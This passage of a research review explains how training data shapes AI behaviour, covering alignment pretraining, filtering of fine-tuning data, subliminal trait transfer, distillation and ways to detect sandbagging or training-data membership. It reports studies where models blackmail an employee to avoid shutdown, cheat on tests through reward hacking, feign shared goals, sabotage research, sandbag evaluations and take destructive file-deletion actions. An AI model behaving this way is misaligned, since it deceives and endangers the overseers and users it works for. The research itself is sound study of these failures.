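Surprisingly, the model with bad examples ended with a misaligned rate of 21%, lower than the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li, Chen and colleagues had proposed for toxicity. However, the model's misaligned rate had already fallen substantially early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples just as often as before. The team could not explain that fall. They also trained only one model of each kind, so chance may have affected the results.

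### Whether the examples must come early

The team also tried adding the examples only in midtraining (the last 9% of base training) or only in an extra 1 billion tokens after base training. The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions for each model, including the post-trained models, which received the helpful, honest and harmless prompt.

| Examples added | Base model | After post-training |
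|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Good, throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Good, midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Good, final 1 billion tokens only | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Bad, throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad, midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Bad, final 1 billion tokens only | 73.5% | 42.6% |

After post-training, good examples in midtraining alone gave about 80% of the improvement from good examples throughout training when the prompt was used, but only about half without it. Midtraining alone used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Good examples in the final 1 billion tokens did almost as well as good examples throughout training, with or without the prompt.

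A developer may therefore be able to correct a model's expectations about AI without repeating pretraining, but a knowledge filter that starts late cannot remove what the model has already learned. Late training can also make a model worse. Bad examples raised the post-trained model's misaligned rate above the unfiltered model's only when they came late, so the last stages of base training need careful checking even though they use little data. Tice's group now plans to work mainly on midtraining, according to *Announcing Geodesic Research*, partly because this lets it start from larger open-weight models.

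Other evidence favours starting early. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflected in the first person on the text so far, guided by a written list of values. One model was trained on these comments throughout, and another only in midtraining. Unlike Tice and colleagues, the team matched the amounts, so both models were trained on exactly the same tokens.

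The researchers then tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Among models with 3 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens, the one trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model. The difference was only about 4 points for models with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. Midtraining alone made the models resist jailbreaks but did not improve their choices in the dilemmas. The early comments improved those choices only when the post-training examples were written in a similar way.

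The two studies may disagree because they tested different things. The synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described situations much like those in its questions, whereas the comments Minder and colleagues used were less similar to the dilemmas. Late training may be enough to teach a model how an AI should act in familiar situations, while values that carry over to unfamiliar ones may take longer to develop.

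### Whether the effect reaches realistic behaviour

Two-option questions show which action a model predicts for an AI, but they don't show what the model would do over a long task. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, could also easily identify the right answers. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. The textbook questions only partially test whether the lesson generalises, because the same model wrote them in the same format on similar subjects.

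In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a more capable model, about the size of its 2025 reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI took a pretrained model and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another on the same amount of their bad examples, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

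On the original questions, the copy with good examples did best and the copy with bad examples did worst, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. This pattern did not hold on seven tests of open-ended conversation. The copies with good and bad examples did about equally well on five of them, and neither did worse than the copy without examples on any of the seven. The three copies had similar average scores on tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating.

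OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making alignment problems more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. If so, explaining the choice an AI faces in a story may matter more than showing the AI behave well. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that some models may only have become better at recognising tests.

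### Stories and blackmail

Anthropic found signs of the same problem in its own products. In a fictional test from 2025, Claude models learned from a company's emails that an employee was about to shut them down and was having an affair, and they often threatened to expose the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was too little safety training on agent tasks, rather than post-training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all the safety training had used ordinary conversations, so when Claude worked as an agent it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

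In a related test, in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the effect of the safety training depended partly on the name. The team also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Although the stories did not feature blackmail, training on them significantly reduced misbehaviour on this kind of test.

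A larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining the reasons for good behaviour matters more than showing it. Fine-tuning Claude on examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

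Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. Classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, helped far less than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest that novels spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that small models cannot apply lessons from everyday settings to such choices. Anthropic may have had more success because it used larger models and its stories explained characters' reasoning more explicitly. But it compared its model with one trained without the stories, not one trained on stories about bad AIs, so the experiment cannot rule out OpenAI's explanation that any discussion of the subject helps.

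Such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on documents that discuss a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuning them. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could develop different values from identical fine-tuning.

### Drift back towards pretraining behaviour

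The lasting influence of pretraining might also undo a developer's corrections. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when someone trains them further, a tendency they call elasticity. They compare the pretraining data and the much smaller alignment data to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the weaker spring more. In simplified form, their theory predicts

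size of pretraining data × change in fit to it ≈ size of alignment data × change in fit to it

where "fit" means how closely the model's output matches each dataset. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, a small amount of new training should disturb the alignment 1,000 times as much. The derivation treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, although in real training the order matters, as the one-weight model showed.

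To test one of their two predictions, which they call resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama models and saved copies at three points. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and later copies on answers written by earlier ones. Training back towards the earlier copy gave a lower loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. For one model, the losses were 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. But the later copy had already passed through the earlier copy's state, which may explain the lower loss without any special pull from pretraining.

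To test the second prediction, rebound, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. After that drop, the decline slowed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this theory and argues that the new examples an aligned model predicts worst are the most likely to cause the reversal.

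The second experiment trained the models directly towards unsafe behaviour, so it does not show that they would drift back under ordinary use or harmless training. Tice and colleagues tested harmless training by giving their post-trained models another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates generally stayed near their post-training levels and did not return to base-model levels.

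Minder and colleagues found that alignment was less stable when they trained their models on 60,000 chemistry examples. One set of harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and 20% to 60% of the time afterwards. The models also followed their intended values less well, though those that had read the comments from the start still did better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage. These results show that alignment can fade during unrelated training, but they don't show that the models were pulled back towards pretraining in particular, because a model can forget its safety training without that happening.

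Good examples in pretraining also gave no reliable protection against harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. All four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and none was consistently safer than the others. Pretraining may still affect how far such damage spreads. In the artificial world of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models learned correct and misaligned versions of the same tasks. After narrow fine-tuning on the misaligned version of the hardest task, the bad behaviour spread further to other tasks in models that had seen more misaligned data in pretraining. The ratio of the change on other tasks to the change on the fine-tuned task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

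## Why behaviours return after their examples are filtered out

Developers also filter post-training data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), other models write most of the example answers, and there are few enough answers for a program to check each one and discard any that show an unwanted behaviour. In several experiments, the behaviour came back after researchers had removed the examples, which suggests that models don't learn a behaviour only from examples of it.

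Researchers call the model that writes the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student.

### How much fine-tuning determines

In June 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. The team took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only Gemini's SFT, and compared them with the released versions. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a programming task that allowed cheating, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones.

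The team had not expected this, and does not claim that it holds for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. But for Gemini at least, SFT data is a promising place to correct bad behaviour.

### Three traits and a change of teacher

In a second update from Google DeepMind that month, Engels and Nanda investigated why filtering SFT data "frequently works surprisingly poorly". They studied three traits that Gemini shows after SFT alone:

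- doubting that the year is 2026, a mistake that a collection cutoff makes possible, when asked to summarise documents from that year;
- blackmail, in a modified version of Anthropic's fictional test;
- distress, which they measured by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong and rating its negative emotion from 0 to 10.

To find where the traits came from, researchers swapped parts of Gemini's training with parts of Olmo 3's, since Olmo 3 does not show these traits. They chose 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on those prompts several times, changing only the source of the answers. One set was Olmo 3's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another set, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote one each.

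Date doubt and blackmail persisted when the student model was trained on Gemini's answers, but not when it was trained on Olmo's. Training on answers from Kimi and GLM confirmed that the choice of teacher mattered. Every run used the same prompts and starting weights, so the difference must have come from the answers.

Distress followed a different pattern, falling when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, while the choice of teacher made little difference. Pretraining may also contribute, because the pretrained Olmo model showed much less distress than the pretrained Gemini model after both were trained on the same Olmo data.

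### Replacing answers and deleting them

Engels and Nanda then looked for the answers responsible. They used a grading model to pick out 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 for which either answer involved roleplay. The table shows what happened to date doubt when they treated the date prompts differently from the rest. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the roleplay prompts.

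| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Did the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Deleted, with their prompts | Gemini's | Yes |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Deleted, with their prompts | Olmo's | No |

Replacing about 7% of the Gemini answers in the student's training data removed its date doubt, but deleting the same answers had almost no effect. After deletion, the student has no examples of how to handle dates, so how it handles them depends on what it learned from the other 9,266 answers. Replacement gives it 734 examples of handling dates differently. Similarly, adding examples of good AI behaviour to pretraining data had a larger effect than filtering out text about AI.

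A filter for blackmail would probably have kept most of the roleplay answers. Engels and Nanda think that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that a student that learns this habit will also play the blackmailer in a dramatic scenario. Other answers also increased blackmail. It rose when Gemini's answers were used for just 89 safety-dataset prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused, even though the other 9,911 answers were Olmo's.

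The experiment doesn't show why the replacements worked. Olmo's answers differed from Gemini's in style as well as content, and *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) notes that Engels and Nanda did not compare correcting the answers with just paraphrasing them. Replacing examples also isn't always better than deleting them. The same paper describes an experiment by Xiao and Aranguri on pairs of better and worse answers. Switching the labels on the most influential pairs reduced a harmful behaviour more than deleting those pairs did, but only at the largest of the three amounts tested.

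### Which explanations survive

The change of teacher shows that pretraining had not made date doubt or blackmail inevitable, since they would then have appeared with any SFT data. It also shows that Olmo's prompts alone were not enough to cause either trait. Pretraining may still explain some of the distress.

Gemini's answers might instead carry hidden signals that only closely related models pick up. Engels and Nanda consider this unlikely because such signals usually pass between models that started from the same weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The student also doubted the date less often than its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but blackmailed more often, so it didn't simply copy its teacher's behaviour.

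Another possibility is that the student infers what sort of assistant wrote the data and then behaves like that assistant in general. In one version of this idea, the model learned what Gemini is like during pretraining, and SFT only identifies it as Gemini. The three traits would then probably have appeared and disappeared together, which they did not. In another version, the student infers the assistant's character from the SFT answers themselves:

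P(character | answers) ∝ P(character) × P(answer 1 | character) × P(answer 2 | character) × …

A hypothetical example shows why deleting examples could fail to remove a behaviour. Suppose there are two equally likely characters, one that doubts the date and one that doesn't, and the doubter is 1% more likely than the other to give each ordinary Gemini answer. The 9,266 answers without dates then favour the doubter by a factor of about 10⁴⁰, so the doubter remains strongly favoured even after the date answers are deleted. But if the developer replaces the date answers with 734 answers that the doubter is 20% less likely to give, the full set favours the other character by a factor of about 10³¹.

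The change is more gradual in real training. When Engels and Nanda randomly mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers in the training data, the student model's doubt about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They consider this only mild evidence that the student infers a character.

The results could also have a simpler explanation, that the filter misses mild forms of the trait in the remaining answers. Engels and Nanda could not tell which explanation was right. If mild examples are the cause, making the filter more sensitive should eventually stop the trait from returning. If the student infers a character from everything the teacher wrote, a developer may have to use a different teacher for at least some of the answers.

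### Subliminal learning

Models can pass on traits through data unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, calling it subliminal learning, and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. Such hidden signals probably don't explain the Gemini results.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers without the instruction. When asked about its favourite animal, the student often named cats. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models also picked up violent tendencies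 from training data that never mentioned violence.

The effect depends largely on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. For example, a model might have two weights, both starting at 0, with its answers about numbers depending on their sum and its answers about animals depending only on the second. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises the second weight to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. Training a student to match this output by gradient descent moves both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student now has half of the teacher's preference for cats, although its training data contained nothing about animals. In a model built differently, the weights that control answers about numbers might not affect answers about animals, and the same training would leave its preferences unchanged.

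Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result for small training steps. If d is the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and the matrix J records how the model's outputs on the training text depend on each weight, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. With a squared-error loss, one small step of imitation changes the student's weights by s = η JᵀJd, and so

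s · d = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is never negative, whatever the training text is about, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher. But the theorem doesn't establish how far the student moves over a full training run, or whether the trait becomes noticeable.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the number of added weights and on the prompt. In one setting, a student model whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training, the figure was only 12.9%. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

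According to Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper, the study looked at simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, and the mechanism remains unclear. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that transfer between different models was possible but weaker.

### Transfer of destructive actions

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a more practical trait. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing a folder's contents. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained student models on the rest.

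The students then faced ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. When teacher and student were both versions of the same Llama model with 8 billion weights, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

Some of this effect came from the student learning to act quickly rather than from a preference for deletion. The teacher's plans were short and went straight to an action. A control student, whose teacher wrote similar plans but preferred reversible actions, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a more realistic test, where the models could investigate before acting, the control behaved almost like the original model, but the student of the destructive teacher still chose a destructive action first 24.9% of the time.

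A language model added to check the filtered plans removed only one of 1,200, and the check did not reduce the transfer. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself may pass on information, because it removed far more of the destructive teacher's plans than of the controls'. The tasks that remain could then reveal something about the teacher, even if every remaining plan is harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, since larger models inherited the preference even when the filter kept most of the data.

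Restricting what the teacher can write may help, but only if the restriction covers the right features. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) forced teachers with different animal preferences to write the same numbers, leaving them free to vary only punctuation, spacing and length. More than 90% of the two teachers' answers were identical, but their students still differed in their animal preferences, now usually in the opposite direction to their teachers. Banning some features of the answers reduced the effect.

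### Cheating transcripts without the cheating

Filtering has also failed on transcripts from reinforcement learning. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and the safety research organisation Redwood Research studied reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating rather than doing the task. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' goals, and sabotage research.

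The researchers then trained a model only on transcripts that contained no cheating, and it still became misaligned. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi takes this to mean that the remaining transcripts contained enough evidence to reproduce the effect. Preventing the cheating from working did help. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which apparently stopped it from associating cheating with other bad behaviour.

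Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, show what the remaining transcripts might contain. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one incorrect test each and told it to pass the tests at any cost. The model cheated 28% of the time. They then kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on them with the instruction removed. After this training, it cheated more on new problems than it had before.

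The solutions were honest, but half of the reasoning passages that led to them mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training on these passages apparently taught the model to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after this training than after training on the same solutions with the instruction left in, so signals specific to one model can't fully explain the effect. However, the training set had only 146 examples, and models that already cheated often did so less after training.

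How much cheating spreads to other bad behaviour is also uncertain. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the basic experiment on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, but left out the test of filtered transcripts. Many of the models learned to cheat, but the results on other misbehaviour were inconsistent. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65% of trials but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of trials on the three other tests reported.

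A filter can fail even when it runs during training. In one experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a student model wrote its own answers and learned to make them more like those of a misaligned teacher model. Before each update, a judge discarded the 15% to 20% of the student's answers that were misaligned or incoherent. The Llama student ended with a misalignment rate of 39.6%, compared with 39.3% without the filter, and the results for two other models were similar.

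### When filtering works

Filtering has worked better in other experiments. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples, which made the models misbehave on unrelated subjects. They scored each example by its estimated influence on this misbehaviour, and filtering by score substantially reduced the misbehaviour. Scoring examples by how harmful they looked could also identify the influential ones.

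*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) filtered UltraChat, a real set of post-training conversations, using a program that predicts which examples will cause misalignment. On multiple-choice tests, this filter produced the smallest increase in misalignment for three of the four models tested, and tied with an ordinary classifier for the fourth. A control discarded half the data at random to check whether having less data explained the benefit.

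Filtering is also more promising when a program can identify the bad examples exactly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or alter the program that checked the answer, so the researchers could detect every case of cheating. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the SFT examples contained cheating. The paper therefore recommends removing such examples before training wherever an exact test is available.

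These results don't contradict the failures. If a few bad examples in otherwise ordinary data cause a behaviour, removing them removes the cause. But if a single teacher with the trait wrote all the data, the remaining answers come from the same source as the deleted ones. Cheating on a puzzle is also easier to define than the habits that might lead to blackmail.

### Inheriting another developer's choices

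A developer that trains on answers from another developer's model can inherit the effects of that developer's data choices. Suppose one company's quality filter happens to favour dramatic fiction, and its model becomes unusually likely to play villains. A second company could use that model to write answers for its SFT data, remove every threat from them, and still produce a model that blackmails. The cause would not appear in the second company's filtering log, even though the log would be accurate.

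Even an unusually open developer faces this problem. Ai2 published Olmo 3's training data, including the SFT answers that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated. Outsiders can read those answers, but the two teachers' developers did not publish their models' full training data. Useful traits may also pass from teacher to student in this way. In one of Dang and colleagues' experiments, a student whose teacher tended to choose reversible actions chose them in 82.7% of trials even when a task called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But the training data still contained reversible actions, so ordinary imitation could explain this result.

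Inheritance can also continue over several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained a chain of ten models, each on the output of the one before. The inherited trait weakened sharply at the first step and much more slowly after that. The researchers estimate that a probe of the models' internal activity would still give 45% of the original teacher's reading after 100 generations, though they tested only ten. A trait that a probe detects may not show in a model's behaviour, especially when the prompts differ from those used in training.

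Developers can reduce the risk by testing teachers before using them, but they can only test for traits they think of. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to search for unknown ones. They had a teacher write data for several unrelated tasks, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same model on each. The skills the copies learned varied between tasks, but a trait of the teacher should change the weights in nearly the same way every time. The method estimates the direction of this shared change as

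û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between tasks. Applying the inverse of S reduces the contribution of skills that vary between tasks. When Egan and colleagues exaggerated the resulting direction in the model's weights, it mentioned its inherited favourite animal in answers on unrelated subjects. They could also remove the direction with almost no loss of ability on the tasks. But the method always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret it.

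## Finding out what was left out of a finished model

An outside evaluator usually has only the finished model, or access to a service that runs it, and not the training data or a version trained without filtering. The evaluator can still test the model on a subject. A high score on a well-made test shows that the model knows the subject, so no filter kept it out, but a low score is harder to interpret.

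### Reasons for a wrong answer

A model may fail to answer a question correctly because it never learned the fact. It may also have learned the fact but then learned in safety training to refuse such questions. Or it may deliberately give a wrong answer when it could give the right one, which researchers call sandbagging. Different tests distinguish these explanations.

| Explanations to separate | Test | How to read the result |
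|---|---|---|
| Ignorance or refusal | Ask the same questions of a version without safeguards | The score rises if the model was refusing and stays low if it was ignorant |
| Ignorance or underperformance | Train the model briefly on correct answers to some questions, then test it on unrelated ones | A large rise suggests hidden knowledge, because the training did not supply the other answers |
| Refusal or underperformance | Read the answers, then test a version without safeguards | Refusals are usually visible and should disappear, but plausible wrong answers may remain |

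A score far below chance also points to underperformance. A model that guesses on 868 four-option questions will nearly always score between 21% and 29%. A score of 10% would mean that the model was avoiding the right answers, which requires being able to identify them. This check misses a model that can answer correctly but answers at random instead. In that case, the recovery tests can provide further evidence by measuring how fast the model relearns the subject.

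A model can also fail a test because the format is unfamiliar. A filter that removes biology exams also removes practice at answering multiple-choice questions. To test for this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after using their blocklist to remove biology research. On the hazardous biology questions, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap remained about 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format could not explain it.

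### Right answers without knowledge

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, more than the 39.9% scored by the model trained with the strong filter. An evaluator who had only that model might mistake its 15 points above chance for knowledge of biology.

The rule works because test writers often word the correct option most carefully. In one WMDP-Bio question about what an enzyme does in influenza viruses, the correct option is both the longest and the most technical.

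O'Brien and colleagues began repairing WMDP by dropping the questions that three language models could answer from the options alone. Without the questions, these models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. One of the models had a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP was published, so it had probably not memorised the test.

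| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The unfiltered model's score also fell by almost 10 points when the team dropped the guessable questions. Some of those questions may just have been easy, so the new score could leave out a little real knowledge as well as guesswork.

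The second repair, which hides the options, gives each answer a score:

score(a) = (1/n) Σ log p(aₜ | question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Here a is an answer of n tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each token. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. Suppose a model gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.1, and each token of a ten-token answer 0.5. The short answer is about ten times as probable overall, but the long one has the higher score.

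The team left out 197 questions that make sense only with the options visible, such as those with "Both A and D" as an option. Since the model never gets the options together, it can't compare their lengths or wording. The method also avoids written refusals, because the model doesn't have to write a reply. But it requires token probabilities, which companies with closed models don't always provide.

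A model can also score well because it has seen the test material. OpenAI added two new benchmarks to its cybersecurity tests of GPT-6 Astra because the older ones use historical software flaws that the model might have read about.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants built on the same checkpoint. The production variants had all their safeguards. Others lacked the separate classifiers that block dangerous biology requests but were meant to refuse such requests themselves. A "railfree" variant had neither kind of biological safeguard.

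In one test, the model had to get around the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders.

| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Production safeguards | 100% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Railfree | 0% |

The railfree variant scored 69.8% on this test. An evaluator with access only to the production variants would have seen only refusals and could not have told whether the model had the ability. OpenAI supplied the updated version a week after SecureBio's first findings, so refusals can change quickly without changes to the pretraining data.

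The first version sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warns that a user could apply that help to a harmful sequence. Test results that recorded only refusals and failures would not show this.

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, where the expert baseline was 21.6%. It scored about the same on a newer version designed to resist shortcuts. SecureBio excluded refused questions from these scores, so a model that refused 40 of 100 questions and answered 36 of the other 60 correctly would score 60% rather than 36%. Excluding them could mislead if the refused questions were harder than the rest, but all four variants in SecureBio's comparison scored between about 59% and 62%.

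These results show that any filter OpenAI used left a great deal of virology in the model, but not whether OpenAI filtered virology out of the training data at all. Anthropic's most capable models also depend on safeguards separate from the knowledge they share. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards so that anyone can use it.

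Removing safeguards does not always bring out everything a model can do. For the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot because refusals would have lowered them. That snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

A model without safeguards can perform poorly for reasons other than missing data. Stephen Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two pandemic experts who used short, open-ended prompts to look for new biological threats with such a model. They found that it struggled to combine known concepts into new scenarios. That could reflect weak reasoning, a gap in the training data or prompts that were too brief.

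### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference approaches the problem from the other side, by testing whether a model trained on a particular text. Training on a document lowers the model's loss on it, so an unusually low loss suggests that the document was in the data. But a simple or repetitive document has a low loss anyway. Stronger methods therefore compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the document:

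score(d) = loss of the reference model on d − loss of the tested model on d

Researchers often report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Many published tests of methods for detecting training data are flawed because they use older documents as examples of training data and newer ones as examples of unseen text. A program can tell these apart by subject or style without using the model. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, instead trained many reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of C4. They tested one of the strongest known methods on models with up to 1 billion weights. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical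 settings.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a more controlled test on OLMo 2 1B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They repeated Ai2's midtraining on 50 billion tokens but replaced a small part of the text with their own documents. They chose these at random, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. Ai2's original model was an almost perfect reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements.

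With this reference model, the AUC was 0.767 for documents the model had seen once. With the threshold set so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of those in the training data. The best variant, which adjusted for how predictable each token was and used a separate threshold for each type of document, caught 31.4%. Without a reference model, every method had an AUC within 0.07 of chance.

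Repetition made documents much easier to detect, and the test began to catch most repeated papers somewhere between four and eight appearances. Pooling documents also helped. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, even if the model had seen each document only once. Reaching the same 80% took 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published checkpoint from before midtraining. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

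### Why absence is harder to prove

Failing to detect a text is only weak evidence that it was left out of the training data, although one clear detection can prove that it was included. If an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a document, and the test that catches 3.8% of such documents does not flag it, the probability falls only to 49.3%. With the variant that catches 31.4%, it falls to 41%.

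Pooling helps less if the filter has removed most of a collection. If 5% of the documents got past the filter, the average effect is a twentieth as large. The number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the evaluator would need about 400 times as many, or 5,200 pairs instead of 13. One document in each pair must be one the model certainly never saw, and such documents are hard to identify without the training data.

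Training on related text further complicates the comparison. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on a scientific paper raised the typical probability of its tokens by about 2.3% more than for its unseen partner. But the model also improved by about 4.3% on other unseen papers from the same archive, because it had trained on similar ones. So a lower loss on a virology paper may only mean that the model was trained on other virology papers.

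Even a perfect membership test would cover only the documents the evaluator thought to check. A model might have learned the same facts from a translation, a summary or another model's answers. To show that a subject is missing, an evaluator must combine many tests of what the model knows, or obtain a complete record of the training data.

### Records that an auditor could check

Developers usually describe their training data in model cards, the documents they publish alongside a model. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) calls the claims in these cards "general and unverifiable". Several proposals would let an outsider check such claims.

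In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), the developer gives an auditor a training transcript containing the data, the code and copies of the weights saved along the way. The developer also has to fix the order of the data and keep the random seeds. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how an auditor could use such copies to check that the developer used no other data. The auditor starts from one saved copy, repeats the training on the listed text and compares the result with the next saved copy:

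‖W′ᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ₊₁‖ ≤ δ

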